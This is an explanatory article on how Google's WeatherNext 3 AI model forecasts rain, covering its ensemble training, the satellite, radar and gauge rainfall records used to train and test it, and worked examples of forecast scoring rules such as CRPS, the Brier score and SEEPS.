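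Exaggerating the differences between forecasts does not improve the score either. A network that forecast 20 mm half of the time and 0 mm the other half would have an average score of 5, no better than the blurred one. A network gets the lowest average score by producing each amount of rain as often as it occurs in that situation. A single pair of forecasts gives little evidence of whether the network does this, but the network trains on a very large number of pairs, so two forecasts per case are enough. After training, it can produce as many ensemble members as its operators want.

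Lang and colleagues compared wind forecasts from two ECMWF models at one and ten days ahead. The model trained on squared error lost small-scale detail between day one and day ten, while members of the CRPS-trained ensemble showed no visible blurring. Alet and colleagues found no general loss of fine detail up to 15 days ahead in the model behind WeatherNext 2. Their evidence is mostly about variables other than rain, which they left out of their main results because they did not trust the rainfall data available for scoring.

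Changing how a model is trained can also reduce blur, without an ensemble. Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's environment ministry, retrained the single-forecast model GraphCast with a modified squared error that no longer rewards smoothing. The finest scale it represented realistically shrank from 1,250 km to 160 km. But a sharp single forecast still shows the storm in only one place and gives no probability that it will be elsewhere.

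CRPS training scores each grid box separately, so it doesn't penalize a network for misjudging how boxes vary together. If a storm will hit one of two neighbouring boxes, a network that forecasts rain in each box independently can score as well as one that always puts the storm in exactly one box, even though it will often forecast a storm in both or neither. Alet and colleagues think the small amount of noise largely prevents this. With only 32 random numbers for the whole globe, the easiest way to get every location right may be to learn how the locations vary together. They present this explanation as likely but not guaranteed.

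Their tests suggest it works reasonably well. They averaged the forecasts over areas from 120 km to more than 3,800 km across, where errors in the spatial pattern would show up. The CRPS of these averaged forecasts was, on average, 8.7% lower than GenCast's, which Google had trained explicitly to produce whole weather maps.

Summarizing the members can blur the forecast. Google offers all 64 members through one of its cloud services, but its other data products contain only summaries, such as the ensemble mean and median. In the two-box example, the mean of a perfect ensemble is 5 mm in each box, which is the same blurred forecast that the training avoided. A user who wants to know the chance of 10 mm needs the members or a probability calculated from them.

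### One network, three kinds of rain

WeatherNext 3's three rain outputs share one network and differ only in their output heads. One head imitates the hourly rain of ECMWF's system, another NASA's IMERG, and the third PARDIG, Google's own estimate, so they can give three different amounts for the same hour and place. Using separate heads avoids the conflict between ERA5's humidity and IMERG's rain that Yuval and colleagues encountered with NeuralGCM, because the shared network can represent one state of the atmosphere and each head can convert it into the rain that its source would show.

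Training adds up the errors of all outputs, and a weight determines how much each output counts. The developers first put the targets on a common scale so that the weights are roughly comparable.

| Rain output | Name in Google's data | Weight in training | Weight of the global-average term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | total_precipitation_1hr | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| IMERG | imerg_tp_1hr | 0.543 | 0.163 |
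| PARDIG | experimental_tp_1hr | 0.75 | 0.225 |

An error in PARDIG rain counts 15 times as much as a comparable error in hourly analysis rain, and more than an error in temperature near the ground, which has a weight of 0.5. These weights matter mainly for the shared layers, because a head with a small weight can still learn its own task well but has little influence on what the rest of the network represents. The weights therefore push the shared layers towards features that help predict rain as satellites observe it, and much less towards features that help predict the rain calculated by ECMWF's formulas.

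Rasp and colleagues point out that training on IMERG may also influence the PARDIG output, because the two outputs share layers. IMERG is therefore not a fully independent record for judging either output.

The global-average term in the table corrects another weakness of scoring each box separately. In early versions, one member might be too wet over the whole globe and another too dry. The total rain on Earth does not vary this much, so forecast totals over large regions would vary too much, even though the difference between members looks like useful spread at any single place. The developers therefore also applied CRPS to each forecast's global average, at 0.3 times the output's normal weight. They used this fix, which they call simple but effective, for rain and cloud cover.

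Training included the satellite records from the start. Google trained the network first on a grid of about 110 km, then on 25 km and finally on 10 km. Of the main network's 570,000 training steps, about 500,000 used the coarsest grid and only 18,000 used the finest, where each step needs far more computing. In the last stages, Google also trained the network to forecast from its own output, for up to eight steps, or 48 hours. Longer forecasts depend on the same six-hour step still working after more repetitions than the network was trained on.

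Between WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3, Google changed the rain data, grid, satellite input and network size together. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) presents Laxmi, a global model from another project that also has a separate head for IMERG rain. Its developers trained additional low-resolution versions to distinguish the effect of the grid from that of the rain data.

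### Starting without a rain map

At each step of a forecast, WeatherNext 3 feeds its predicted rain into the next step. At the first step, it has no earlier prediction to use and no recent rain measurements. NASA releases the Final version of IMERG, which was used in training, about three and a half months after the event. Faster versions come out after 4 and 14 hours, but the network was not trained on them. Rasp and colleagues write that PARDIG was also not available soon enough. ECMWF's rain is missing too, because it is a running total that starts at zero when an ECMWF forecast begins.

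A main run of WeatherNext 3 begins without a map of recent rainfall, and the model has to infer the rain from clouds, humidity and wind. A network that always had rain maps during training would perform badly without them, so the developers hid them most of the time. In 90% of cases, they replaced a rain input with its long-term average, as at the first step of a real forecast. In 2%, they supplied part of the input, as at the second step, when the model has one six-hour block of its own rain predictions. In the remaining 8%, they supplied all of it.

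The same method fills gaps in the historical data. The satellite mosaics go back only to 2016, and IMERG Final currently ends in September 2025, but the production model's training data run to June 2026.

Google DeepMind now advertises a near-real-time stream of PARDIG on its product page, with a rain map every 15 minutes, but does not give the delay. If the maps arrive within a few hours, a later version of WeatherNext could overcome this limitation by starting from an estimate of the rain that has just fallen. The benefit would probably be largest in the first hours of a forecast, when existing areas of rain mostly persist.

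### A new forecast every hour

WeatherNext 3 runs every hour, but analyses are six hours apart, so it fills the gaps with ECMWF forecasts. For a start at 09 UTC, it takes the 06 UTC analysis and uses ECMWF's three-hour forecast from it in place of a 09 UTC analysis. The satellite images are actual observations and run up to 14 UTC.

Rasp and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know at 16 UTC whether it will rain at 18 UTC. With the assumed delay of seven hours, the newest available hourly run started at 09 UTC, nine hours before the time being forecast. If new runs started only every six hours, the newest available would have started at 06 UTC, 12 hours before. Hourly updating therefore shortens the lead time by three hours in this case. The reduction depends on the time of day, in a pattern that repeats every six hours.

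| Time of the query (UTC) | Start of the newest hourly run | Start of the newest six-hourly run | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 06 | 06 | 0 |
| 14 | 07 | 06 | 1 |
| 15 | 08 | 06 | 2 |
| 16 | 09 | 06 | 3 |
| 17 | 10 | 06 | 4 |
| 18 | 11 | 06 | 5 |

Hourly updating helps most at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, just before the next six-hourly run arrives. It brings no benefit at 01, 07, 13 and 19 UTC, when the hourly and six-hourly schedules offer the same forecast.

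To measure how hourly updates affect rain forecasts, the researchers compared WeatherNext 3 with the same model restricted to four runs a day. They scored hourly rain from the PARDIG output against IMERG and counted lead time from when a forecast would be available to users. Hourly updating lowered the CRPS, especially for the next few hours. The hourly system's forecasts were about as accurate as the six-hourly system's forecasts with two to three hours less lead time.

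That is nearly all of the average age difference between the runs, which suggests that the satellite images contain useful information about coming rain. The 09 UTC and 06 UTC runs in the example rely on the same ECMWF analysis, and the later run's only new observations are three more hours of images. If these contained little information about rain, starting from a three-hour-old forecast instead of an analysis should have gained far less. The test doesn't measure the full value of the images, however, because the six-hourly runs used them too.

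Forecasts actually arrive slightly later than the test assumed. Google's schedule lists delivery 7 hours and 10 minutes after the start for the in-between runs and about 7 hours and 45 minutes, give or take 15 minutes, for the six-hourly runs. At 16 UTC, the 09 UTC run would therefore usually still be ten minutes from delivery. The longer delay for the six-hourly runs slightly increases the benefit of hourly updating. Averaged over a day on this schedule, the newest available forecast is three hours more recent with hourly updating than with the six-hourly runs alone. It is only about two hours more recent than the newest forecast from WeatherNext 2, which delivers its forecasts after 6 hours and 50 minutes.

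In its announcement, Google linked the hourly runs to storms and fronts that appear suddenly. A line of storms absent from the 11 UTC images may be visible by 14 UTC, and a run that includes the later images can project it into the evening. But the newest image is about two hours old when the forecast arrives, and a brief shower can form and end in that time.

The benefit shrinks for later days. By the fifth day, errors have been growing for so long that a three-hour difference hardly matters. For winds, temperatures and other upper-air variables, Rasp and colleagues estimate that an improvement of about 5% in the medium range is roughly equal to six hours of lead time. By that estimate, three hours would correspond to an improvement of 2.5%. Rain may behave somewhat differently, but a gain of 50% several days ahead would need a different cause.

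Google limits the in-between runs to 48 hours, about 41 of which remain when users receive the forecast. A run from 09 UTC on Monday, for example, arrives shortly after 16 UTC and ends at 09 UTC on Wednesday. It can help with plans for Tuesday, but plans for Thursday depend on the four main daily runs, as they would without hourly updating.

Hourly updating does not contribute to the published CRPS gains against IMERG, MRMS and rain gauges, because Rasp and colleagues used only forecasts that started at 00 and 12 UTC for those comparisons and counted lead time from the nominal start. Those forecasts used satellite images, which may have helped at short lead times.

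## The rainfall records used to train and test the model

*PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google's own rainfall record, cites an estimate that only 13.4% of the world's land has enough rain gauges to meet the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for monitoring annual totals. The oceans have almost no gauges. Any global rain map is therefore an estimate, and calling a forecast "accurate" means only that it comes close to one particular record.

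Shalev and colleagues compared several rainfall records for 2016 to 2023 and found large differences in how much of the globe had rain. At an average moment, at least 0.1 mm an hour was falling on 18.2% of the globe in ERA5, 10.2% in IMERG Final and 7.4% in PARDIG. A forecast that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore show rain over at least 8% of the globe where IMERG had less than 0.1 mm an hour. Average amounts were much closer, between 0.108 and 0.123 mm an hour.

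### Rain gauges and the size of a grid box

A rain gauge's opening is usually about 20 cm wide, while a 10 km grid box covers 100 square kilometres. Even a perfect forecast for the box will therefore differ from the readings of many gauges in it. Meteorologists call this representativeness error, and it also makes forecast improvements look smaller.

Suppose a quarter of a box stays dry, half gets 4 mm of rain and the remaining quarter gets 8 mm, so the average is 4 mm. The table compares three forecasts for the box, with a gauge that could be anywhere in it.

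| Forecast for the box | Error against the box average | Average error at the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm |
| 5 mm | 1 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 4 mm | 0 mm | 2 mm |

Replacing the 6 mm forecast with the 5 mm forecast halves the error against the box average but cuts the error at the gauge by only 17%. Even the perfect forecast is still off by 2 mm there. Percentage gains measured at gauges will therefore tend to be smaller than those measured against a gridded record, whatever the quality of the model. This gap shrinks over longer periods because rainfall totals vary less within a box. A probability forecast could also reduce the gap by giving the range of rainfall within the box, but it would have to learn that range from measurements at points or over very small areas.

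Rasp and colleagues took their gauge data from Synoptic, a company that collects readings from many networks, including those of national weather services and amateurs. Such collections need cleaning. Shalev and colleagues, who also used Synoptic, kept 36,678 of 46,298 stations. They dropped duplicates, gauges that report only when it rains, and 44 stations with coordinates in the open ocean, in some cases because an amateur's longitude had the wrong sign.

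The remaining stations are very unevenly spread. Only 2,841 of them, fewer than 8%, lie within 30 degrees of the equator, which covers half of the Earth's surface. An average over all gauges is therefore a poor measure of forecast accuracy in the tropics, where Google's remark about less dependable forecasts might matter most.

### Ground radar over the United States

MRMS fills the gaps between gauges with about 180 ground radars. A radar sends out microwave pulses and measures the echo from raindrops. The strength of the echo depends much more on the size of the drops than on the amount of water, so a formula that converts echo strength to rainfall correctly in one storm can be wrong in the next. The beam also gets higher above the ground with distance because the Earth curves, so it may miss what happens below it. Mountains can block the beam completely.

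Google tested its forecasts against a version of MRMS called Pass-2, which corrects the hourly radar estimates with gauge readings. Rasp and colleagues consider MRMS more accurate than IMERG. They left out areas with low-quality radar data, which probably removed parts of the mountainous West. Even with those areas included, MRMS covers less than 2% of the Earth's surface.

MRMS has a grid spacing of about 1 km, but Rasp and colleagues subsampled it to about 5 km to save computing. This normally means keeping every fifth value in each direction instead of averaging, so each remaining value still describes about one square kilometre. If they did it this way, each forecast value describes an area about 100 times as large as each MRMS value does, so the MRMS test has a milder form of the mismatch at gauges.

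### IMERG: many satellites and a monthly gauge correction

IMERG starts from the GPM Core Observatory, an American and Japanese satellite that carries a rain radar and a microwave radiometer. NASA combines the data from both instruments into a rain estimate called CORRA. CORRA is the best calibrated part of the system, but the radar scans a strip only about 245 km wide and returns to the same place only every few days.

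Other satellites carry microwave radiometers but no radar. The radiometers measure natural microwave radiation from below, which raindrops and ice particles alter. *Integrated Multi-satellitE Retrievals for GPM (IMERG) Technical Documentation* (Huffman, Bolvin and colleagues, 2023) explains how NASA turns these readings into rain rates, adjusts them to CORRA and combines them on a 10 km grid every half hour.

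IMERG fills the remaining gaps between satellite passes by morphing, which moves the observed rain areas along with the air flow from NASA's analyses and forecasts. Infrared images from geostationary satellites become important about 90 minutes before or after a microwave overpass, according to NASA's dataset page. These images show how cold the cloud tops are, which is only a rough guide to the rain underneath. *GPROF-IR* (2026) reports that IMERG's infrared estimate alone is considerably less accurate than the merged product. The quality of an IMERG value therefore depends on how close in time it is to a microwave overpass.

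For the Final version, NASA combines the month's satellite total with a rain gauge total for each area of land, then scales the half-hourly values to match the combined total. If the satellite total is 80 mm and the combined total is 100 mm, every half-hourly value rises by 25%. This corrects the monthly amount, but it cannot add a shower that the satellites missed or correct the timing of one recorded at the wrong hour.

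Shalev and colleagues compared hourly values from IMERG Final, version 07, with MRMS. When IMERG showed at least 1 mm in an hour, MRMS did too in 54% of cases. When MRMS showed at least 1 mm, IMERG did too in 56% of cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 mm barely changed these figures (54% and 58%), but raising it to 15 mm reduced them to 19% and 7%. Some of the disagreement comes from small displacements and from errors in MRMS, but a forecast that matched IMERG perfectly would still be wrong about many individual hours of rain on the ground.

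Snow is a known weakness of IMERG. Version 07 is the first to use microwave data over snow and ice, and in *IMERG V07 Release Notes*, Huffman, Bolvin and colleagues (2024) advise users to examine its snowfall estimates critically. They report that CORRA misses or underestimates snowfall over land, and that this error carries into IMERG through calibration. IMERG can also overestimate. In December 2023, its estimates for isolated spots in eastern Siberia averaged more than 1 mm an hour for the whole month, or over 740 mm in total. Farmani and Behrangi compared IMERG with MRMS over snow-covered ground from 2018 to 2020. They found notable improvement in version 07 but describe both microwave and infrared estimates as seriously limited in cold regions.

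Errors also vary by region. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations* (2026) compares IMERG with Stage IV, another US record made from radar and gauges. IMERG was modestly too wet in the central and eastern states and clearly too dry over high ground in the West. *GPROF V08* (2026) found that, in two dry years in Austria, the microwave method behind version 07 overestimated rain by 85% against a local gauge network, while ERA5 overestimated it by 15%. The 85% applies to the microwave estimates before IMERG calibrates them and corrects them with gauge data, so the error in the Final version should be much smaller.

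A newer version can also be less accurate in some places. Version 07 corrected a programming error that had placed all microwave rain estimates between 75°N and 75°S one grid box too far east, and NASA's tests show better overall agreement with radar. But *Dynamics and Model Representation of Two Contrasting Extreme Precipitation Events* (2025), a study of two storms in the Sahel, uses version 06 because version 07 underestimated short, intense rain near the Guinea coast more than version 06 did.

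Huffman and colleagues report an apparent jump in the satellite estimates when the GPM Core Observatory moved to a higher orbit in November 2023. The jump falls almost exactly between WeatherNext 3's training years, which ended in 2023, and its test year, 2024. They do not give the jump's size, but a similar manoeuvre by an earlier satellite in 2001 lowered CORRA's tropical values by about 6% over the ocean and 4% over land. The gauge correction reduces such jumps over land but not at sea.

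IMERG's grid boxes lie half a box east or west of WeatherNext 3's, so Rasp and colleagues interpolated the training data. Halfway between a box with 10 mm of rain and a box with none, for example, interpolation gives 5 mm. The network was therefore trained on a slightly smoothed version of IMERG, although the tests use the original grid.

### PARDIG: a network that fills in the gaps of one satellite

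In September 2026, Rasp and colleagues wrote that PARDIG (Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM) was substantially closer than IMERG to ground radar and gauge measurements. They promised details in another paper, which appeared in November and was written by Shalev and colleagues.

PARDIG learns directly from CORRA where and when the GPM Core Observatory took measurements. The satellite makes about 250,000 measurements an hour, each covering a patch about 5 km across. PARDIG is a smaller network related to WeatherNext 3. For each measurement, it predicts the rain rate from satellite images and ECMWF's fields of wind, temperature and humidity, covering the period from about two hours before the measurement to two hours after. Because these inputs cover the whole globe, the trained network can also predict rain rates where the satellite took no measurements, producing a complete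 map every 15 minutes.

The network estimates probabilities for 14 ranges of rain rate, and a fixed rule converts them into one number. PARDIG records at least 1 mm an hour where the probability of that much rain reaches 32%, and at least 25 mm an hour where the probability of that much reaches 16%. Shalev and colleagues chose these thresholds so that each amount occurs about as often in PARDIG as in CORRA. A 50% threshold would leave hardly any heavy rain in the maps, because heavy rain at an exact spot almost never reaches that probability.

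Heavy rain appears in PARDIG at a realistic frequency but often in the wrong place. When PARDIG showed at least 25 mm in an hour, MRMS agreed in 24% of cases, compared with 11% for IMERG.

The next table gives the critical success index for hourly rain of at least 1 mm. The index is the number of cases in which both the tested record and the ground record reached 1 mm, divided by the number in which at least one did. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The radar columns cover 2016 to 2023, and the gauge column 2018 to 2023.

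| Record | MRMS, United States | Radar, Europe | Radar, Japan | Gauges worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| IMERG Final | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| HRES, first hours of each forecast | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| ERA5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

PARDIG beat IMERG at 89.9% of the gauges, and its lead was larger within 30 degrees of the equator (0.36 against 0.24) than elsewhere. PARDIG's developers ran this comparison themselves, using only years from the network's training period. But they did not train it on ground radar or gauges, and its agreement with radar in the United States and Japan was just as good in 2024 and 2025, after the training period. The evidence that PARDIG is the better hourly rain record is therefore strong where ground measurements exist. Even so, an index of 0.36 at the gauges is far from perfect agreement, although part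 of the shortfall comes from comparing rain over an area with rain at a point.

IMERG was still better at 4.6% of the gauges, mainly in high mountains such as parts of the Rockies and the Alps. Over the Alps, PARDIG also shows too little precipitation in winter relative to summer. Shalev and colleagues suspect the cause is the satellite's radar, which is not very sensitive to light snow and drizzle. A network trained on measurements that miss drizzle will learn to leave it out, which may partly explain why PARDIG has the smallest rainy area of the records compared. The satellite's orbit reaches only about 67 degrees north and south, so nearer the poles PARDIG extrapolates from what it learned elsewhere.

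Over Central Africa, South Asia and the South American monsoon region, PARDIG's daily rain peak comes about an hour after ERA5's and one to two hours before IMERG's. ERA5 is known to put the peak too early, but without a dense radar network there, nobody can yet tell whether PARDIG or IMERG is right.

According to Shalev and colleagues, WeatherNext 3 was trained on a slightly earlier internal version of this record with a very similar design. Rasp and colleagues list microwave soundings among that version's inputs, whereas the public near-real-time version does not use them. The scores in the table are therefore a good guide to the quality of the training data, but not a direct measurement of it.

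The public stream is delayed by 2 to 8 hours (4.9 hours on average on 7 November 2026), so a future WeatherNext model could probably use it to supply the missing starting map of rain.

### Training records, test records and the links between them

The table lists the rainfall records Google used to train and test the model. The training years are for the version Google tested on 2024 data. A second test compared the production system's forecasts for six weeks in July and August 2026.

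| Record | Coverage | Resolution | Used for training | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF rain (ERA5, then HRES) | global | 25 km, then 10 km; hourly | yes, 1959–2023 | no |
| IMERG Final | global | 10 km; half-hourly | yes, 2000–2023 | yes, 2024 only |
| PARDIG | global | 10 km; every 15 minutes | yes, 1999–2023 | no |
| MRMS Pass-2 | contiguous United States | 1 km; hourly | no | yes, 2024 and summer 2026 |
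| Rain gauges | land, very uneven | single points; hourly | no | yes, 2024 and summer 2026 |

IMERG is the only rainfall record used for both training and testing. It is also the only global test record, so every worldwide result for rain over the oceans depends on data that the model was trained to reproduce. MRMS and the rain gauges are not direct training targets. WeatherNext 3 does train on weather station data, but only on temperature and humidity readings.

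Several of the records in the table use rain gauge data, so they are not fully independent. NASA adjusts IMERG to monthly gauge totals, and MRMS Pass-2 includes hourly gauge corrections. A single American gauge could be used to adjust IMERG, correct MRMS and test the model. WeatherNext 3 therefore learned something from gauges by training on IMERG, though monthly totals contain little information about individual showers. In the United States, agreement between the MRMS and gauge results is also weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were unrelated.

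NASA raises gauge totals before using them in IMERG, to make up for rain and snow blown past the gauges. Rasp and colleagues describe no such correction for their test gauges, so a forecast that matched IMERG perfectly could look too wet at a windy station.

PARDIG uses no gauges. It is trained on CORRA, which IMERG uses for calibration, so both records can inherit CORRA's weakness in snow. A good score for the PARDIG output against IMERG may partly reflect this shared source. PARDIG also has a faint link to ground measurements through ECMWF's ERA5, which supplied its atmospheric fields for the years before 2016 and takes in combined radar and gauge rainfall for the eastern United States.

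Scoring the PARDIG output against MRMS or gauges is the most independent test available, because the record used to train that output contains no direct ground measurements of rain. The only sizeable remaining connection between the training and test data is that the same network also learned from IMERG.

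## How the accuracy of a rain forecast is scored

After choosing a reference record, testers need a rule for calculating the error between a forecast and the measured amount. For a single forecast, they can take the difference in millimetres. An ensemble predicts many amounts, and most of its members will be wrong even when the ensemble as a whole is good, so testers score the members as a set. Rasp and colleagues use CRPS as their main score for WeatherNext 3, and also use the Brier score, reliability diagrams and a version of CRPS for larger areas.

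### CRPS for a small ensemble

In words, the score is:

CRPS = mean distance between the members and the observation − half the mean distance between the members

For M members x₁ to x_M and an observed amount y, the formula is:

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose an ensemble's four members predict 0, 0, 1 and 3 mm. The double sum pairs every member with every member, including itself, which makes 16 pairs. Their distances add up to 20 mm, so the mean is 1.25 mm and half of that is 0.625 mm. This part of the score depends only on the forecast, while the other part also depends on how much rain falls.

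| Rain that falls | Mean distance from the members | Half the mean distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1 mm | 0.625 mm | 0.375 mm |
| 1 mm | 1 mm | 0.625 mm | 0.375 mm |
| 3 mm | 2 mm | 0.625 mm | 1.375 mm |
| 10 mm | 9 mm | 0.625 mm | 8.375 mm |

The subtraction rewards the ensemble for its spread, as it does in the training of WeatherNext 3. Without it, an ensemble would score best on average if all its members predicted the median of the likely amounts, and users would see no uncertainty.

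A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its error in millimetres. A single forecast of 1 mm, the mean of the four ensemble members, would score 1 mm on a dry day and 2 mm if 3 mm fell. The ensemble does better in both cases and worse only when the rainfall is close to 1 mm.

### The fair version and ensemble size

Four members give only a rough picture of a model's range of likely outcomes. With 400 members, the same model would usually get a lower CRPS even though it is no better at predicting the weather. For a perfectly calibrated ensemble of M members, the average CRPS is higher than that of an infinitely large one by a fraction 1/M, which is 25% for four members and 2% for 50. Roberts (2026) points out in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* that the formula also favours small ensembles with too little spread.

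The "fair" CRPS corrects for this by leaving out the pairs that match a member with itself. In the example, the remaining 12 pairs have a mean distance of 1.667 mm, half of which is 0.833 mm. The score falls to 0.167 mm on the dry day and to 1.167 mm if 3 mm falls. This version estimates the score of an infinitely large ensemble, so it can be used to compare ensembles of different sizes.

The correction works only if the members are independent draws from one distribution. Roberts shows that adjusting the members jointly in post-processing can lower the fair score while making the spread too large. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's earlier ensemble model, uses the plain version of the score because the model's members reused a limited set of starting states. WeatherNext 3's members come from two separately trained networks, and Rasp and colleagues also chose the plain version.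 The plain version also has the advantage of describing the ensemble that users receive.

The 2024 tests used the fair version of the score for ENS because only 48 of its members had been downloaded. The comparison therefore treats ENS as if it had infinitely many members, while WeatherNext 3's score includes the penalty for having only 64. By the 1/M rule, this favours ENS by about 1.6%, which is negligible beside a gain of 60%.

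The fair version gives a perfect score of zero whenever all members but one match the observation exactly, whatever the last member predicts. This affects dry weather in particular. On a dry day, an ensemble of 0, 0, 0 and 8 mm and one of 0, 0, 0 and 80 mm both get a fair score of zero, while their plain scores are 0.5 and 5 mm. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026) describes an "almost fair" mixture of the two versions that removes the problem.

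### The Brier score and honest probabilities

Many users need a probability for one event, such as more than 1 mm of rain in six hours. The Brier score for such a forecast is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, only the 3 mm member exceeds 1 mm, so the forecast probability is 0.25. The score is 0.0625 if the day stays dry and 0.5625 if 3 mm falls. Testers average the score over many cases.

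Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEEPS4ALL* that CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores at all thresholds. On the dry day, the ensemble gives a probability of 0.5 for every threshold from 0 up to 1 mm, so the Brier score there is 0.25. From 1 up to 3 mm, the probability is 0.25 and the score is 0.0625. Adding the scores over the whole range gives 0.25 × 1 mm + 0.0625 × 2 mm = 0.375 mm, the CRPS in the table. Brier scores at separate thresholds can therefore show whether a gain in CRPS comes from light or heavy rain. Rasp and colleagues stopped at 4 mm in six hours because heavier rain was too rare for a reliable comparison.

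CRPS and the Brier score are both proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a score as proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score would not be proper without squaring the difference between probability and outcome. The table shows the average scores of a forecaster who correctly believes that the chance of rain is 25%. The last column uses the unsquared difference.

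| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 25%, forecasting 25% gives the best expected Brier score. Scoring by the plain difference between forecast and outcome would instead reward a forecast of 0%, so a developer who used it to train or select models would end up with falsely certain forecasts.

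### Reliability diagrams

To check calibration, testers group forecasts by their stated probability and count how often it rained. A reliability diagram plots the forecast probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. If it rains after 70% of the forecasts that gave a 70% chance, the point for that group lies on the diagonal.

*Forecast verification*, a reference website by the JWGFVR, an international group of forecast-testing specialists, includes a made-up year of daily forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them, or 68%. The forecast was dry on the other 245 days, but it rained on 23 of them, or 9%. These forecasts are overconfident if they are read as probabilities of 100% and 0%. On a plot of observed frequency against forecast probability, the point for the rain forecasts lies below the diagonal and the point for the dry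 forecasts lies above it.

Rasp and colleagues describe forecasts below the diagonal as overconfident, which fits the high probabilities. If a curve lies below the diagonal at low probabilities too, the fault is instead a bias towards rain, meaning the model predicts the event too often.

The forecaster in the example could fix the calibration by announcing 68% instead of 100%, and 9% instead of 0%. Both points would then lie on the diagonal. The Brier score would fall by 23%, from 0.167 to 0.128, although the forecaster would still pick out the same 120 days as the wetter ones. Better calibration helps anyone who acts on the probabilities, but it doesn't require the forecaster to get better at telling wet days from dry ones.

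A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones. It rained on 105 days of the year, so someone who gave a 29% chance of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score would be 0.205, worse than the overconfident forecaster's.

### Scoring an area instead of a point

Pooled CRPS measures how well an ensemble represents neighbouring grid boxes together, which ordinary CRPS does not measure. Testers replace the values in a patch of the map with their average or maximum, in both the forecast and the reference record, and then calculate CRPS as usual. Rasp and colleagues do this around every grid point, using patches of several sizes.

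Two ensembles can score the same in each box but differently when the boxes are combined. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring boxes. Every member of one large ensemble puts the storm in exactly one box, half of them in the left and half in the right. Another ensemble gives each box a separate 50% chance, so a quarter of its members have two storms and a quarter have none. Both ensembles have a CRPS of 2.5 mm in each box. For the average over the two boxes, which is certain to be 5 mm, the first ensemble scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.625 mm. Their scores for the maximum, which is certain to be 10 mm, are also 0 and 0.625 mm.

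Average pooling is useful for rivers because they collect rain from their whole catchment. Maximum pooling suits someone managing a city's drains, who wants to know how hard it will rain in the worst-hit district.

### What a 50% reduction means

A 50% reduction in CRPS or the Brier score halves the average error relative to one baseline, but it does not make the forecasts right twice as often. In the made-up year, 304 of the 365 yes-or-no forecasts were right and 61 were wrong. The Brier score for forecasts of this kind equals the share that were wrong, so halving it would leave about 30 wrong forecasts. The share of right forecasts would rise from 83% to 92%, which means the forecaster would be right about 10% more often.

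A small change in the forecasts can also reduce CRPS by a large amount. If the member with 1 mm in the four-member ensemble predicted no rain instead, the members would be 0, 0, 0 and 3 mm. CRPS on a dry day would fall from 0.375 to 0.1875 mm, a 50% reduction. If 3 mm fell, it would rise from 1.375 to 1.6875 mm. At a place where nine days in ten are dry and 3 mm falls on the tenth, the average would still improve by 29%, entirely because the change removes drizzle from the forecasts on dry days. The Brier score for more than 1 mm would not change, because the probability would still be 0.25.

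Percentages also depend heavily on the size of the baseline's error. In the next table, the new forecast is better by 0.06 mm in every row. The scores are invented and were chosen to reproduce Google's three published maximums.

| CRPS of the baseline | CRPS of the new forecast | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 mm | 0.04 mm | 60% |
| 0.20 mm | 0.14 mm | 30% |
| 0.60 mm | 0.54 mm | 10% |

Errors measured against rain gauges are high for every model because a gauge measures rain at a point, while a forecast covers a grid box. Errors are also larger for 24-hour totals than for six-hour ones. A 10% gain against gauges could therefore be as large in millimetres as a 60% gain against IMERG. It could also be smaller, since this mismatch between point and grid box can hide part of the improvement. Comparing the two gains in millimetres requires the scores themselves, not just the percentages.

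Rasp and colleagues saw the same effect with wind. Measurements at weather stations are so noisy that the forecast error is already high at the shortest lead times and grows relatively little afterwards. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (2025), Haiden, Janousek and colleagues give the mismatch with stations as one reason why ECMWF's scores have improved less for forecasts near the ground than for those of the upper air.

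ECMWF tracks how many days ahead the CRPS of its ensemble rain forecasts, scored against gauges, stays at least 10% below that of a forecast based only on past climate. For daily totals outside the tropics, the limit is about seven days. At that range, a 10% reduction in CRPS is the whole advantage that one of the world's best ensembles has over the climate-based forecast.

### SEEPS: adjusting for the local climate

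CRPS is measured in millimetres, so wet places affect a global average more than dry ones. An error of 3 mm may be trivial in a monsoon but serious in a semi-desert. SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space) adjusts for this difference. WeatherBench 2 uses it to score forecasts by dry, light and heavy categories.

A day with no more than 0.2 mm counts as dry. Past measurements at each station, month by month, determine the boundary between light and heavy rain, placed so that light rain is twice as common as heavy. Rodwell (2011), in *Developments in precipitation verification*, gives typical boundaries of 3 to 15 mm a day for Europe. SEEPS then penalises each wrong category according to how rare the missed event is. If 70% of days are dry, 20% light and 10% heavy, the penalties are:

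| Forecast | Dry day observed | Light rain observed | Heavy rain observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Light | 0.71 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Heavy | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0 |

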